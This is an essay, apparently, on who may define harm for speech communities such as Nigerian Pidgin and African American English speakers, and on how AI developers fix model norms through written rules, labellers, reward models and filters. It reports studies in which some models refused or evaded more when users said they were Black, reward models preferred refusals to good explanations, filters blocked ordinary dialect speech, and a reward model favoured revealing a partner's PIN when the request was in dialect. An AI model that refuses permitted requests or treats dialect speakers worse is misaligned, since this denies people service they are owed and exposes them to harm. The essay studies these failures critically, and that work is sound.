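# Who may define harm for a speech community that has no institutional representative

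## Speech communities without a standard-setting body, and how models get their norms

A company that builds a voice assistant for Nigeria has to decide whether the assistant should reply in Nigerian Pidgin when addressed in it, and which Pidgin words it should treat as insults. Friends tease each other with *mumu*, which means a fool, but the word can hurt when a stranger says it, and it is unclear how people would take it from a machine. If the language were French, the company could begin with the Académie française, whose dictionary marks words as vulgar or pejorative. Nigerian Pidgin is one of the most widely used languages in West Africa, but it has no academy whose rulings its speakers generally accept.

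Every developer of a language model (the company or group that trains it and decides how it should behave) makes decisions like this one in every language the model handles. Most of the world's languages have no institution like the Académie that could state their speakers' views about what is rude or demeaning. Before asking who may define harm on these speakers' behalf, we have to know who they are.

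### Who makes up a speech community

The linguist Leonard Bloomfield wrote in 1933 that a speech community is a group of people who interact by means of speech. That definition covers nearly everybody, and later writers narrowed it in different ways.

In *The Speech Community* (1968), the linguist John Gumperz defined a speech community as any set of people who talk to each other regularly using a shared stock of signs, and whose usage differs markedly from that of the people around them. It can be a small band, a nation, an occupational association or a street gang. Its members need not all speak one language, but they share social norms about which way of speaking suits which occasion, and these norms tie their ways of speaking into a system.

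William Labov, who studied the speech of New York City in the 1960s, defined a speech community as people who judge speech alike, even if they speak differently. Ronald Wardhaugh quotes and discusses this definition in *Speech Communities*. New Yorkers of every social class agree that pronouncing the *r* in a word like *car* sounds better, whether or not they do it themselves. In southern England the most prestigious accent drops that *r*, so people there belong to a different speech community although they also speak English. They share a judgement against dropping the *h* in words like *house*, but that judgement is unimportant in New York.

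The anthropologist Dell Hymes emphasized rules of use, which govern who may say what to whom, and in what manner. One of his examples is the Ngoni of Malawi. Most Ngoni have given up their ancestral language for that of a people they conquered, but they still use the new language in Ngoni ways, which they regard as essential to being Ngoni. Hymes also distinguished participating in a speech community from being a member of it. Someone may know the grammar and the rules of use, and others may still refuse them membership because of their accent or birth.

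These definitions overlap, but they classify some people differently. A woman who grew up in Lagos and has lived in Houston for twenty years may rarely speak Pidgin with anyone now. Gumperz's test of regular interaction would then exclude her. Labov's test would include her as long as she hears *mumu* the way people in Lagos hear it. Hymes's test would also require that she know when she may say it and that other speakers accept her as one of them. Hymes kept to an earlier definition of the speech community as a local unit, allowing exceptions only as a caution, and that definition would exclude most diasporas.

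Labov's test looks the most useful for deciding what counts as harm, because calling a word an insult is an evaluation. But if the community consists of the people who agree about which words hurt, anyone who disagrees is excluded by definition, and the community will always appear unanimous. Surveys in Labov's tradition also often drew their maps from a handful of linguistic features, as Ben Rampton points out in *Speech Community and Beyond*, and different features turned out to have different social distributions. Drawing the line by *mumu* may therefore give a different set of people than drawing it by another word. Richard Hudson, whom Wardhaugh cites, concluded that the search for the true boundaries of a speech community is a wild goose chase.

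Hudson is probably right, but a developer still has to ask somebody. A workable definition keeps Labov's and Hymes's focus on norms but drops the requirement of place: a speech community is a set of people who share norms for using and judging a language variety, whether or not they share a territory or an organisation. Sharing is a matter of degree, so members can agree on most norms but disagree on a few, including who counts as a member. One person can also belong to several such communities.

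Rampton also observes that nobody inside a bureaucracy needs the word "community", because formal criteria already identify who the clients, pupils or middle managers are. Researchers use the word for people who do not fit such institutions. It therefore tends to appear where there is no membership list, and a company that promises to "consult the community" has often named the problem of whom to consult without solving it. Rampton adds that scholars help to create the communities they describe. A developer that labels a set of recordings "Nigerian Pidgin" also does this to some extent.

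### Varieties with an authority and varieties without one

"Variety" is the neutral word for any language, dialect or creole. A dialect is a variety that belongs to a region or social group and that people regard as part of a larger language. That judgment has little to do with grammar. Hindi and Urdu are almost identical grammatically, Gumperz notes, and so are Serbian and Croatian, but their advocates treat them as separate languages.

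A creole is a full language that grew out of sustained contact between several languages, often under colonial rule or slavery. According to *On Language Models for Creoles* (Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021), it starts as a pidgin, a simplified second language that adults develop because they have no language in common, and becomes a creole when their children grow up with it as a first language. A diaspora community is a group whose members live in several countries but keep a sense of common origin, and often a common language.

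French, Spanish and many other national languages have an academy, a body with a recognised claim to set standards for spelling and usage. English has never had one, but its speakers hardly notice because dictionaries, schools and publishers maintain the standard. A variety can manage without an academy if it has enough other institutions to support it. Many dialects, creoles and diaspora languages lack an academy and have few of these other institutions, for reasons that vary considerably between them.

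African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many, but not all, Black Americans use. In AAE, *she be working* means that she works regularly, and a speaker would not use it merely to say that she is at work now. But schools, employers and newspapers enforce a different standard, and to them AAE can look like standard English with mistakes. A developer may not notice that AAE has its own norms to ask about.

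Nigerian Pidgin, which is a creole despite its name, is easier to recognise as a separate language. Lent and colleagues report that it has 100 million speakers and no standardised spelling, and that creoles in general may be absent from news, education and official documents even where people use them for most other things. Nigeria's 1999 constitution provides for the use of English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba in the National Assembly, but not Pidgin. Haitian Creole, by contrast, has had an official academy since 2014.

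In 1968 Gumperz wrote that people pay little attention to social appropriateness in pidgins and trade languages, and do not usually conduct friendships in them. This description fits creoles badly, even if it was true of trade jargons. Lent and colleagues describe creoles as often an important part of local identity. A developer who applied Gumperz's view to Nigerian Pidgin would wrongly conclude that it has no norms of respect.

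Insults can also vary among speakers of the same creole. Lent and colleagues give two sentences in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, that both mean John is a lecher: *John sibei hum sup one* and *John very buaya sia*. The first more likely comes from a Chinese speaker and the second from a Malay speaker. *Buaya* is the Malay word for crocodile, so a list of English insults would miss it, as would a list of Malay insults based only on literal meanings.

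Romani is an Indo-Aryan language whose speakers live in many European states and beyond, and are a majority in none. Gumperz mentions it only in passing, alongside Yiddish, as a linguistic island among other languages. Its speakers tend to be bilingual and keep their own language for talking among themselves. Several states recognise Romani as a minority language, but a body that one state sets up has no obvious authority over speakers in another. Where people keep a language for use among themselves, a developer also has to ask whether they want a machine to speak it at all.

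### How a developer fixes a model's norms

A language model learns a good deal about politeness and insult from its training text. Developers also specify how the model should behave, using written rules, human comparisons of answers, a reward model, filters and tests. Together, these methods are called value specification. Companies combine them differently, but each method requires someone to decide what is offensive. Where no institution represents a speech community, that person is usually an employee or a contractor.

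OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the written rules for its models as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company also collects public feedback and says this has led to many changes.

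The rules are ranked: some bind everyone, while others are defaults, the model's best guess where neither the user nor the business that built the application has stated a preference. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roast, and the model should generally go along because the rule against abuse ranks below the user's request. One person can therefore change what the model treats as abuse in one conversation, but a speech community cannot change it for its members, because the ranking includes only instructions from the company, application builders and users.

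OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a version since replaced, also limited local adaptation. In the company's own products, localisation could override only the lowest rank of rules, which covered matters such as tone and style, unless the law required more. A government could therefore obtain a broader local exception by passing a law, while a speech community with no government could hope only for changes to those lowest-ranked rules.

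OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. One of the values is care, which includes following "relevant social and professional norms", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For an assistant in Lagos, this is better than a fixed list of bad words, but it leaves open whose norms are relevant. A more intelligent model will not necessarily help. OpenAI had argued in March that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values.

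A developer needs training data to make a model follow written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, workers known as data labellers compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. OpenAI intended the first draft of its rules, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidance for these labellers and for researchers, and was already working on ways for models to learn from the document directly. Where labellers compare answers, the people hired for the job decide which is better. If none of them speaks Pidgin, they will either guess or judge a Pidgin answer by English norms of politeness.

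Labellers are slow and cost money, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score high.

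An invented example shows how this affects a small group. Suppose 100 labellers compare a reply that uses *mumu* as a tease with a safe reply that avoids it. Ninety do not know Pidgin, and 72 of them prefer the safe reply. The other ten know it, and nine of them prefer the tease. The safe reply gets 73 of the 100 votes, a lead of about 1 point (the natural logarithm of 73/27). If the developer had used only the ten speakers, the tease would have led by about 2.2 points. The difference comes from who was in the labelling pool, and it can arise even if nobody at the company held any view about *mumu*.

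A safety filter is a program separate from the main model, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Engineers choose the examples it learns from and the score at which it blocks. For a creole, errors can arise before the filter runs if the developer first sorts text by language. In 2021, Lent and colleagues ran a language-identification tool on a Nigerian Pidgin sentence that begins *Pikin wey like to play*, and the tool labelled it English with about 87 percent confidence. Across their data, the tool tended to choose European languages, including ones unrelated to the creole in question. Better tools exist now, but a developer who sorted text that way would send Pidgin to the English filter and so apply English ideas of insult to it without anyone having decided to.

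Finally, OpenAI released a test suite along with its 2026 account, designed to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. That is sensible, and the company also runs narrower tests. But whoever writes the test cases decides which failures the tests can detect. If no case involves Nigerian Pidgin, a model that insults Pidgin speakers or refuses their ordinary jokes can still pass.

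### Why doing nothing is also a decision

The company with the voice assistant cannot avoid setting norms for Pidgin by doing nothing about the language. If it adds no rule, hires no Pidgin-speaking labellers and writes no tests, the assistant will still reply in some language and treat some words as insults. Quite possibly it will answer in standard English, and people who want good service will learn to address it in English, which is a rather strong norm about Pidgin.

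Asking the model to depart from its defaults works well enough when users want an answer in a different language. It works less well for a filter, which users generally cannot switch off, and hardly at all for what the model writes about Pidgin speakers to other people, who have no reason to ask for anything different.

So the developer will decide, deliberately or by neglect, what counts as harm in a language variety, and the people affected share norms but have no agreed representative to state them. A linguist in Ibadan, a radio presenter, a comedian or the company's own Nigerian staff could each give the company an answer about *mumu*, drawing on knowledge it lacks. But none of them has an accepted claim to speak for the others, and if the company picks one, it has chosen the speakers' representative for them.

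## What counts as harm to a speech community

Suppose the voice assistant in Lagos annoys one user by calling him *mumu*, and misinterprets another user's question, asked in Pidgin, about the dose of a medicine. The second user may not be annoyed, because she doesn't know the answer is wrong, but she could end up in hospital. It would be odd to need a community's ruling before calling the wrong dose a harm, but it is hard to see how else to settle whether calling someone *mumu* is one.

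### Harm and offence

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning anything in which the person has a stake, such as health, income, privacy or reputation. He was writing about what the criminal law may forbid, and for that purpose he counted only setbacks that also wrong the person. A shopkeeper's loss of customers to a better shop would not count, because nobody has wronged the shopkeeper.

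Many philosophers hold a counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. For a language model, it is often unclear what "without it" means. A Pidgin speaker who gets poor answers from a company's assistant may still be better off than with no assistant, and by that comparison the company has only helped. If the company closed its telephone line when it launched the assistant, the fair comparison is with the clerk who used to answer in Pidgin. Researchers who study dialect and AI mostly compare the service with what speakers of the standard variety get, which is strictly a test of equal treatment rather than of counterfactual harm. It is a reasonable baseline for a product offered to everybody, since the company could have built it to work for everybody.

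Comparing each filter with one that works properly also avoids a familiar puzzle about the counterfactual account. If every filter on the market blocks the same Pidgin joke, a user blocked by one would have fared no better with another, so no single company seems to have made her worse off. The comparison with a working filter gives the sensible result that they all fail her.

Feinberg treated offence separately, in *Offense to Others* (1985), as an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, embarrassment or annoyance, that someone else wrongfully causes. It usually passes without affecting the person's interests. Hearing *mumu* once from a machine is probably an offence, but it becomes a harm when a caller hears it at every request for a bank balance and finally gives up and pays someone else to make the call. Harm without offence is at least as common, because people cannot resent a decision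 they never learn about. A developer who counts complaints will therefore miss much of the harm and include many complaints about mere irritation.

### Harm to speakers and harm to the group

If a model gives a thousand Pidgin speakers the wrong dose of a medicine, we could describe the harm to those thousand people completely without mentioning a community. Stereotypes can also harm people who have never used the model, for example if its answers to employers describe Pidgin speakers as dishonest.

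Some losses affect something that speakers share. Suppose the assistant understands 95 percent of requests in English and 80 percent in Pidgin. Each user who switches to English benefits. But if nearly everyone switches, there is less written Pidgin and less reason to write it, and speakers who would have liked to keep using it have fewer people to use it with. The community may then be worse off even though each user chose sensibly.

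A community may have no interests apart from those of its members, but the members can have an interest in a language that other people also use. Harm to a group is therefore easier to dispute than the harm from a wrong dose, which everybody can see. A mother who wants her children to write only in English, for instance, may see no loss in the example.

### Worse service

Researchers often divide the harms of AI systems into allocative harms, where a system withholds resources or opportunities, and representational harms, where it lowers a group's social standing. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to software that recognises or produces speech. Its examples of allocative harm include medical dictation programs that make more errors with accented speech, which can result in the wrong drug or dosage.

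Small grammatical differences can cause a chatbot to serve dialect speakers badly. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with questions that a program had rewritten in several English dialects. When a question about a product contained the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered 6 of 108 wrongly. When the question dropped "is", as AAE and Singlish allow, it failed on 25 of 36 because it searched for other products instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues) found accuracy up to 20 percent lower on multiple-choice questions in non-standard English, and traced most of the loss to three grammatical rules, including the one that drops "is". A developer could fix a fair amount of this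 without consulting anyone about values.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for similar failures in reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models. They used 1,843 requests from the public collection RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, after removing items that contained computer code. They converted the requests and answers to AAE with ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules, then checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

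Some individual failures are alarming. For the request "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234". For "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored "1234" above the refusal. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for withholding the PIN in one variety and disclosing it in another. This reward model's overall accuracy fell by only 1 point, so a good average does not rule out serious failures. Other failures were overly cautious. For "What identity theft?", a reward model scored a refusal above a good explanation.

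The rewritten texts are the study's weak point. AAE-speaking linguistics students had earlier rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In the PIN case, the rules also altered the refusal, producing spellings such as "deh" for "the", but left "1234" unchanged. The reward model may have scored the refusal lower because of its odd spelling. Mire and colleagues also compared 2,365 real AAE texts with standard versions written by people. Nine reward models scored the AAE higher, six scored it lower and two showed no significant difference, whereas all 17 had favoured standard English over the rule-made texts. The study therefore provides good evidence that reward models judge answers less accurately in this rule-made AAE, but only weak evidence that they generally penalise AAE as people write it.

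In a further test with the rule-made texts, all 17 scored a standard English reply to an AAE request higher than an AAE reply. Whether that is a harm depends partly on whether AAE speakers want replies in AAE, and they disagree about this.

Repairing the reward model would not be enough. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), a study of the whole process of building a language model, found that disparities between dialects enter at every stage, and that single fixes reduced the gap they targeted without closing the underlying one.

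### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayal

In the 1960s, psychologists played listeners recordings of one speaker in different accents or languages and asked what sort of person each voice belonged to. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this "matched guise" method to language models in 2024. They gave models pairs of tweets, one in African American English (AAE) and one in standard English, and examined which adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences the models linked to the writer. According to Harvey and colleagues' summary of the results, the models associated AAE with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. When the text named the writer's race, the models were comparatively favourable. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' associations with a stated race and their associations with a dialect.

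Hofmann's pairs could not show whether the models were reacting to race or prestige, because AAE and standard American English differ in both. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices. They gave ten models 260 statements in all four varieties and measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For tenants, negative adjectives were about 20 percent more probable after Pidgin than after standard American English, and "corrupt" and "lazy" were about two thirds more probable. For neighbours, Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign", while AAE raised that of "shady" by 74 percent. Nigerian Standard English attracted fewer negative adjectives than standard American English,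 so Nigerian origin by itself does not explain the bias against Pidgin.

Dialect alone does not necessarily explain why a model judges the four varieties differently. Orji told Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) that it must, since a statement keeps its meaning in all four. But the AAE tweets and their standard versions come from a collection that Hofmann's group also used, and Harvey and colleagues object that the paid translators who wrote the standard versions tidied punctuation and often cut swear words. A model may be reacting to the swearing. The Pidgin sentences have a different weakness, since a language model produced them and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

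The effects are also small, only modestly larger than the differences Abdullah and Orji found when they compared a person who likes red with one who likes blue. Both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable for a Pidgin-speaking roommate, which does not look like an ordinary stereotype. The study measured the probability of words, not housing decisions. Its results give landlords good reason to test a screening tool before using it, but they don't show how many tenants such tools have turned away.

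### Caricature and erasure

A model that imitates a group's speech can end up mocking its members. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had models continue the conversations in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. The model best at identifying AAE grammar used it least in its own turns. Instructing models to use more AAE would not easily fix this. De Timmerman and colleagues cite one study in which models told to match the user's variety produced more stereotypes, and another in which African Americans found writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they imitated it.

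Erasure can happen even when a company believes it has included a language variety. Online platforms such as Wikipedia publish in Naija, a Nigerian Pidgin, while the BBC broadcasts to several countries in West African Pidgin English. Doğruöz, Shode and Aremu found in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* that the two differ in vocabulary and word order and do not represent each other. A developer who collected BBC text and labelled it "Nigerian Pidgin" would leave Naija out while recording it as covered.

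Models can also remove a language variety from what people have written themselves. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five small open models edit emails, posts and news articles containing expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. Asked to make the text more professional, the models removed 37.1 percent of the distinctive vocabulary, such as *prepone* (to move a meeting forward), but 71.5 percent of the markers of politeness and social position, for example by changing "Respected sir" to "Hello". The paper also reports an average of only about 10 percent per text, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless many of the texts contained no such expressions. The pattern is still plausible, because a program designed to preserve meaning when editing will tend to treat forms of address as inessential.

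### Blocked speech and missed abuse

Filters can fail a speech community by blocking harmless messages and by letting abuse through. The classic evidence on blocking comes from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues of widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that models trained on these labels classified tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Labellers who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Much of the error therefore came from labellers not knowing which dialect they were reading.

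Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters block harmless speech and miss abuse for the same reason, which is that they classify messages by their words rather than by what the messages do. A slur that a group has reclaimed, for example, can be an attack from one person and affection from another. In an earlier test, four systems correctly classified only 18 to 40 percent of the harmless uses of such slurs. Conversely, an adult who asks a child to keep their chats secret may use no suspicious words. A developer who makes a filter less sensitive to spare people's jokes will also let through more abuse of the same people, unless the filter gets better at telling the jokes from the abuse.

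The argument about the cause is persuasive, but we know less about whether both failures affect the same people. Most evidence of wrongful blocking concerns dialects of English, and most evidence of missed abuse concerns languages with little training data. When Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages, only one system had its highest rates of wrongful blocking and missed abuse in the same language. *DIA-HARM* (2026), which tested disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects, found that scores for human-written text fell by a fairly small 1.4 to 3.6 percent when a program converted the text into dialect.

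### Which harms an outsider can recognise

Kinds of harm differ in how much one has to know about a community's norms to recognise them. An outsider can recognise the harm when a model gives away a PIN, because the owner's interest in keeping it private does not depend on how anyone speaks. Whether a word was an insult or a greeting depends on the norms that make the speakers a speech community. Most kinds of harm include some part that an outsider can recognise and some part that depends on those norms.

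| Kind of harm | What an outsider can establish | What needs the community's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | Whether an answer is correct, or a secret stays secret | Whether a correct answer is acceptably put |
| Lost opportunity | Whether equally qualified applicants get different results | Usually nothing |
| Demeaning portrayal | Whether a model links "lazy" to one variety more than to another | Whether a phrase that looks friendly belittles people |
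| Erasure | Which varieties or expressions are missing | Whether their absence is a loss |
| Caricature | How far a model's usage differs from that of speakers | Whether the result is mockery |
| Ordinary speech blocked | That a filter blocked a message | Whether the message was ordinary |
| Abuse undetected | Threats, extortion, requests for secrecy | Whether an unfamiliar word was meant to wound |

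In the last two rows, one often cannot even count the errors without the community. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied programs that detect emotion in text. They note that "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to white Americans but is often banter among African Americans. To determine which tweets with many AAE features were really angry, they used only the labels of African American annotators who were fluent in AAE. Measured this way, one popular program wrongly detected anger in 60 percent of such tweets, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The better programs generally agreed more with outsiders about anger than with the AAE speakers, so a company that had hired only outsiders to label the tweets would have seen less of the problem.

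But there were only three of these AAE-speaking annotators, and about a quarter of the tweets in question had a label from just one of them. Dorn and colleagues call the labels "silver" rather than "gold" because three people cannot speak for the whole group. Their judgement is still much better evidence than an outsider's guess.

The same distinction limits what we can conclude from the 4-point drop in the reward models. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer in standard English remains the better one after translation. That is safe for a PIN or a sum, but less safe for two pieces of advice that differ in tone, where AAE speakers might have chosen the answer judged worse in standard English.

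### An email made more professional

The edited emails are a hard case because the user asked for the edit. A woman in Bangalore applying for a job in London may get exactly what she wanted when the model turns "Kindly do the needful" into "Please complete the task". But if she is writing to a senior official in Delhi and the model changes "Respected sir" to "Hello", she could lose the official's goodwill. An outsider can count the missing expressions in both emails but can't tell from the count whether she is better or worse off. That depends on how her readers will take the new wording, which is best judged by people who share their norms. Navneet and colleagues checked their results with existing annotations and a language model. They asked no speakers, but plan to consult native speakers later.

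When the researchers told the models to preserve regional expressions, average erasure fell by only 29 percent. If a user asks a model to keep her wording and it doesn't, anyone can verify her complaint. A developer can therefore offer a setting that reliably keeps people's phrasing without first deciding whether losing "kindly" is a harm.

The setting would not resolve whether the group is harmed. Each edit may help the writer, but together the edits may make Indian English rarer in offices. An outsider could measure that change over time, but some speakers would regret it and others would welcome it.

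### A blunter answer to a question in dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated the effect of sounding like a member of a group from the effect of claiming to be one. They had two models write one-sentence responses to 2,219 prompts from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish or standard English.

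One of the models never refused. The other was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users said "I'm Black" than when they said "I'm White", but it almost never refused when they wrote in AAE and gave no biography. Nearly all these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The model evaded 630 times when users said they were Black, 116 times when they wrote in AAE and 95 times when they wrote in standard English without a biography. The biography therefore apparently caused most of the evasions, and AAE had no advantage over standard English. Penalising people for mentioning their race is worse service, and people can object to it without knowing AAE.

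The answers themselves are harder to classify. Asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models tended to mention only vague "legal trouble" to users who had said they were Black or Singaporean, but told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted of corruption and gone to prison. Haq and Saldías worry that dialect speakers get rawer and possibly more hostile material, although the average increase in negativity was slight. But the blunt answer is better for someone who wants to know what happened to Jackson, and an outsider can check that it is true. If the subject were Black Americans in general, an outsider could still check the facts, but it would be up to the people described to judge whether the wording was frank or contemptuous.

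AAE speakers might also object to the test. Its AAE instruction begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers drafted it with the help of a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but did not recruit native speakers. If speakers regard the instruction as a caricature, the study measures how a model responds to an imitation of their speech.

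## What it means to have standing to define a harm

Suppose an AAE speaker reads the instruction that Haq and Saldías wrote for their test and thinks it mocks the way she talks. She could write to them to object, to describe what it was like to read, to explain why it sounds like an impression of a Black speaker, to ask for a vote on the next version, or to demand that nobody use it again. Most people would agree that she has standing to object, but fewer would agree that she has standing to make that demand, at least before hearing from other AAE speakers.

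Standing is a recognised claim to take part in settling a question. It comes in at least five strengths, and a company that promises a community "a voice" could mean any of them.

### From complaint to veto

Standing to complain is the weakest kind. If a user of the assistant in Lagos has it, the company must answer her objection, though the answer may be no. With standing to testify, she can expect the company to treat her account as evidence of what happened, for instance that the assistant called her *mumu* in front of her customers and they laughed. Standing to interpret means the company has to start from her view of whether *mumu* was a tease or an insult in that setting. Standing to decide gives her a share in choosing the rule, perhaps through a vote. A veto lets her block a rule that everyone else wants, but not choose its replacement.

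People can hold one of these without the others. The three AAE speakers who labelled angry tweets for Dorn and colleagues interpreted the tweets, but this gave them no vote on how anyone used the results. A singer who can forbid a company to copy her voice has a veto over that use, but no say in what else the company builds.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, similarly treat voting as only one way to influence a decision, along with speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest or belonging to a union. They also include a passive form of influence, in which decision makers have to review the effects on people who take no part. A developer could give Pidgin speakers this passive influence by testing its filter on Pidgin before release, without talking to any of them.

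Expertise is different from standing. A Dutch linguist who has studied Nigerian Pidgin for thirty years may predict better than most speakers how people in Port Harcourt will take a word. The company would be wise to ask her, but it doesn't wrong her by not asking. A sixteen-year-old in Port Harcourt who has never thought about the question has a better claim than she does to a say in what counts as harm.

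Legitimacy belongs to decisions and institutions. A rule about *mumu* is legitimate if the people who live under it have good reason to accept it even if they dislike it. Giving them standing helps but doesn't guarantee legitimacy, because a company could hear everyone with a claim and then count the votes dishonestly.

Standing in court is narrower. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Passing this test only lets her bring the case, which a judge then decides, so it is a strong form of standing to complain. The test suits a patient who got the wrong dose much better than a speech community whose language is slowly going out of use.

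### Being affected

A maxim in Emperor Justinian's law code required everyone's approval for whatever affects everyone alike. Many writers credit the modern version, the all-affected principle, to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Fung and Gray recount that he also saw it might let Latin Americans vote in United States elections.

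The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, that we can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it. He concluded that everyone whom a decision might affect should have a vote, and accepted that for many questions this means everybody in the world. For the assistant, that would include the company's shareholders and English-speaking customers who might pay more if the company hired Pidgin-speaking staff. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of setting the boundaries of the group that decides.

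Being affected by a decision may not give someone even a small say in it. In an example from the Australian National University's *Thesis Proposal Review*, Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer affects Sherlock, but he has no right to any power over it. One remedy is to count only important interests. Mark Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A customer who cannot make herself understood at her bank has such an interest at stake, but a shareholder whose dividend falls slightly does not.

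People with more at stake might also deserve more votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to weight votes. Suppose the company asks 100 people about a joke that 90 of them mildly enjoy and the other ten, whom the joke is about, find humiliating. With equal votes, the joke stays by 90 to 10. If votes are proportional to how much the joke affects each person, and it affects each of the ten 20 times as much as each of the others, the joke is removed by 200 to 90. Under an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, everyone gets the same total voting power to spread over many decisions, and the ten could save theirs for this one. Proportional weights seem fairer in this example, but to set them someone has to measure how badly the joke hurts the ten, which the vote was supposed to help settle.

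The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone subject to the law in question. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that it has serious difficulties and may work best as part of the all-affected principle. An AI developer's rules suggest why the all-subjected principle is not enough by itself. Users are subject to those rules in a loose sense, but a landlord's screening tool built on the developer's model could mark a woman as lazy because she writes Pidgin, and she may never have used the model.

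Dahl and Goodin wrote about governments, while most contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to companies and other organisations. In its most modest use, the principle requires somebody to investigate when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. That is enough to support standing to complain and testify. People with an important interest at stake also have a good claim to a share in the decision, but not to a veto, since almost any rule will disappoint someone. Being affected by something does not make a person good at interpreting it. The woman whose customers laughed knows that they laughed, but she may have misread the laughter if she learned Pidgin last year.

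### Membership

Members of a speech community have a better claim than outsiders to interpret its language, because their use of the language creates its norms. If Pidgin speakers treat a word as an insult, it is an insult in Pidgin, regardless of its etymology or how a dictionary published in London defines it.

Membership also gives people standing to make some decisions. People who share a practice generally get to run it as long as they don't injure anyone else, as a chess club sets its own rules without consulting outsiders. For communities that keep Romani among themselves, whether a machine should speak it is plausibly such a decision. A veto makes sense there, although it remains unclear who could exercise it. The case for a veto is weaker for Nigerian Pidgin, which people of many backgrounds use with strangers. In both cases, someone has to determine who is a member, which is often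 disputed.

Pidgin speakers may not yet have a norm for a bank's computer using the word *mumu*, because until recently no such computer had used it with them. If so, a speaker whom the company consults is helping to make a norm rather than reporting one, and her opinion should count no more than any other speaker's.

### Knowledge from experience

Someone who wants to know whether an organisation is racist would do better to ask its members of colour than its white members. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, use this example to introduce standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position shapes and limits what they know, and that a marginalised position can provide some advantage in knowing. Karl Marx and later Marxists argued that workers are better placed than their employers to recognise exploitation, and feminists in the 1970s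 and 1980s extended the argument to women.

The advantage does not come automatically. Many standpoint theorists accept the achievement thesis, that members of a group have to work out a standpoint together by comparing their experiences and questioning what they have learned to see as normal. A Pidgin speaker who has always switched to English at the bank may think this is good manners until she hears how many other speakers resent it.

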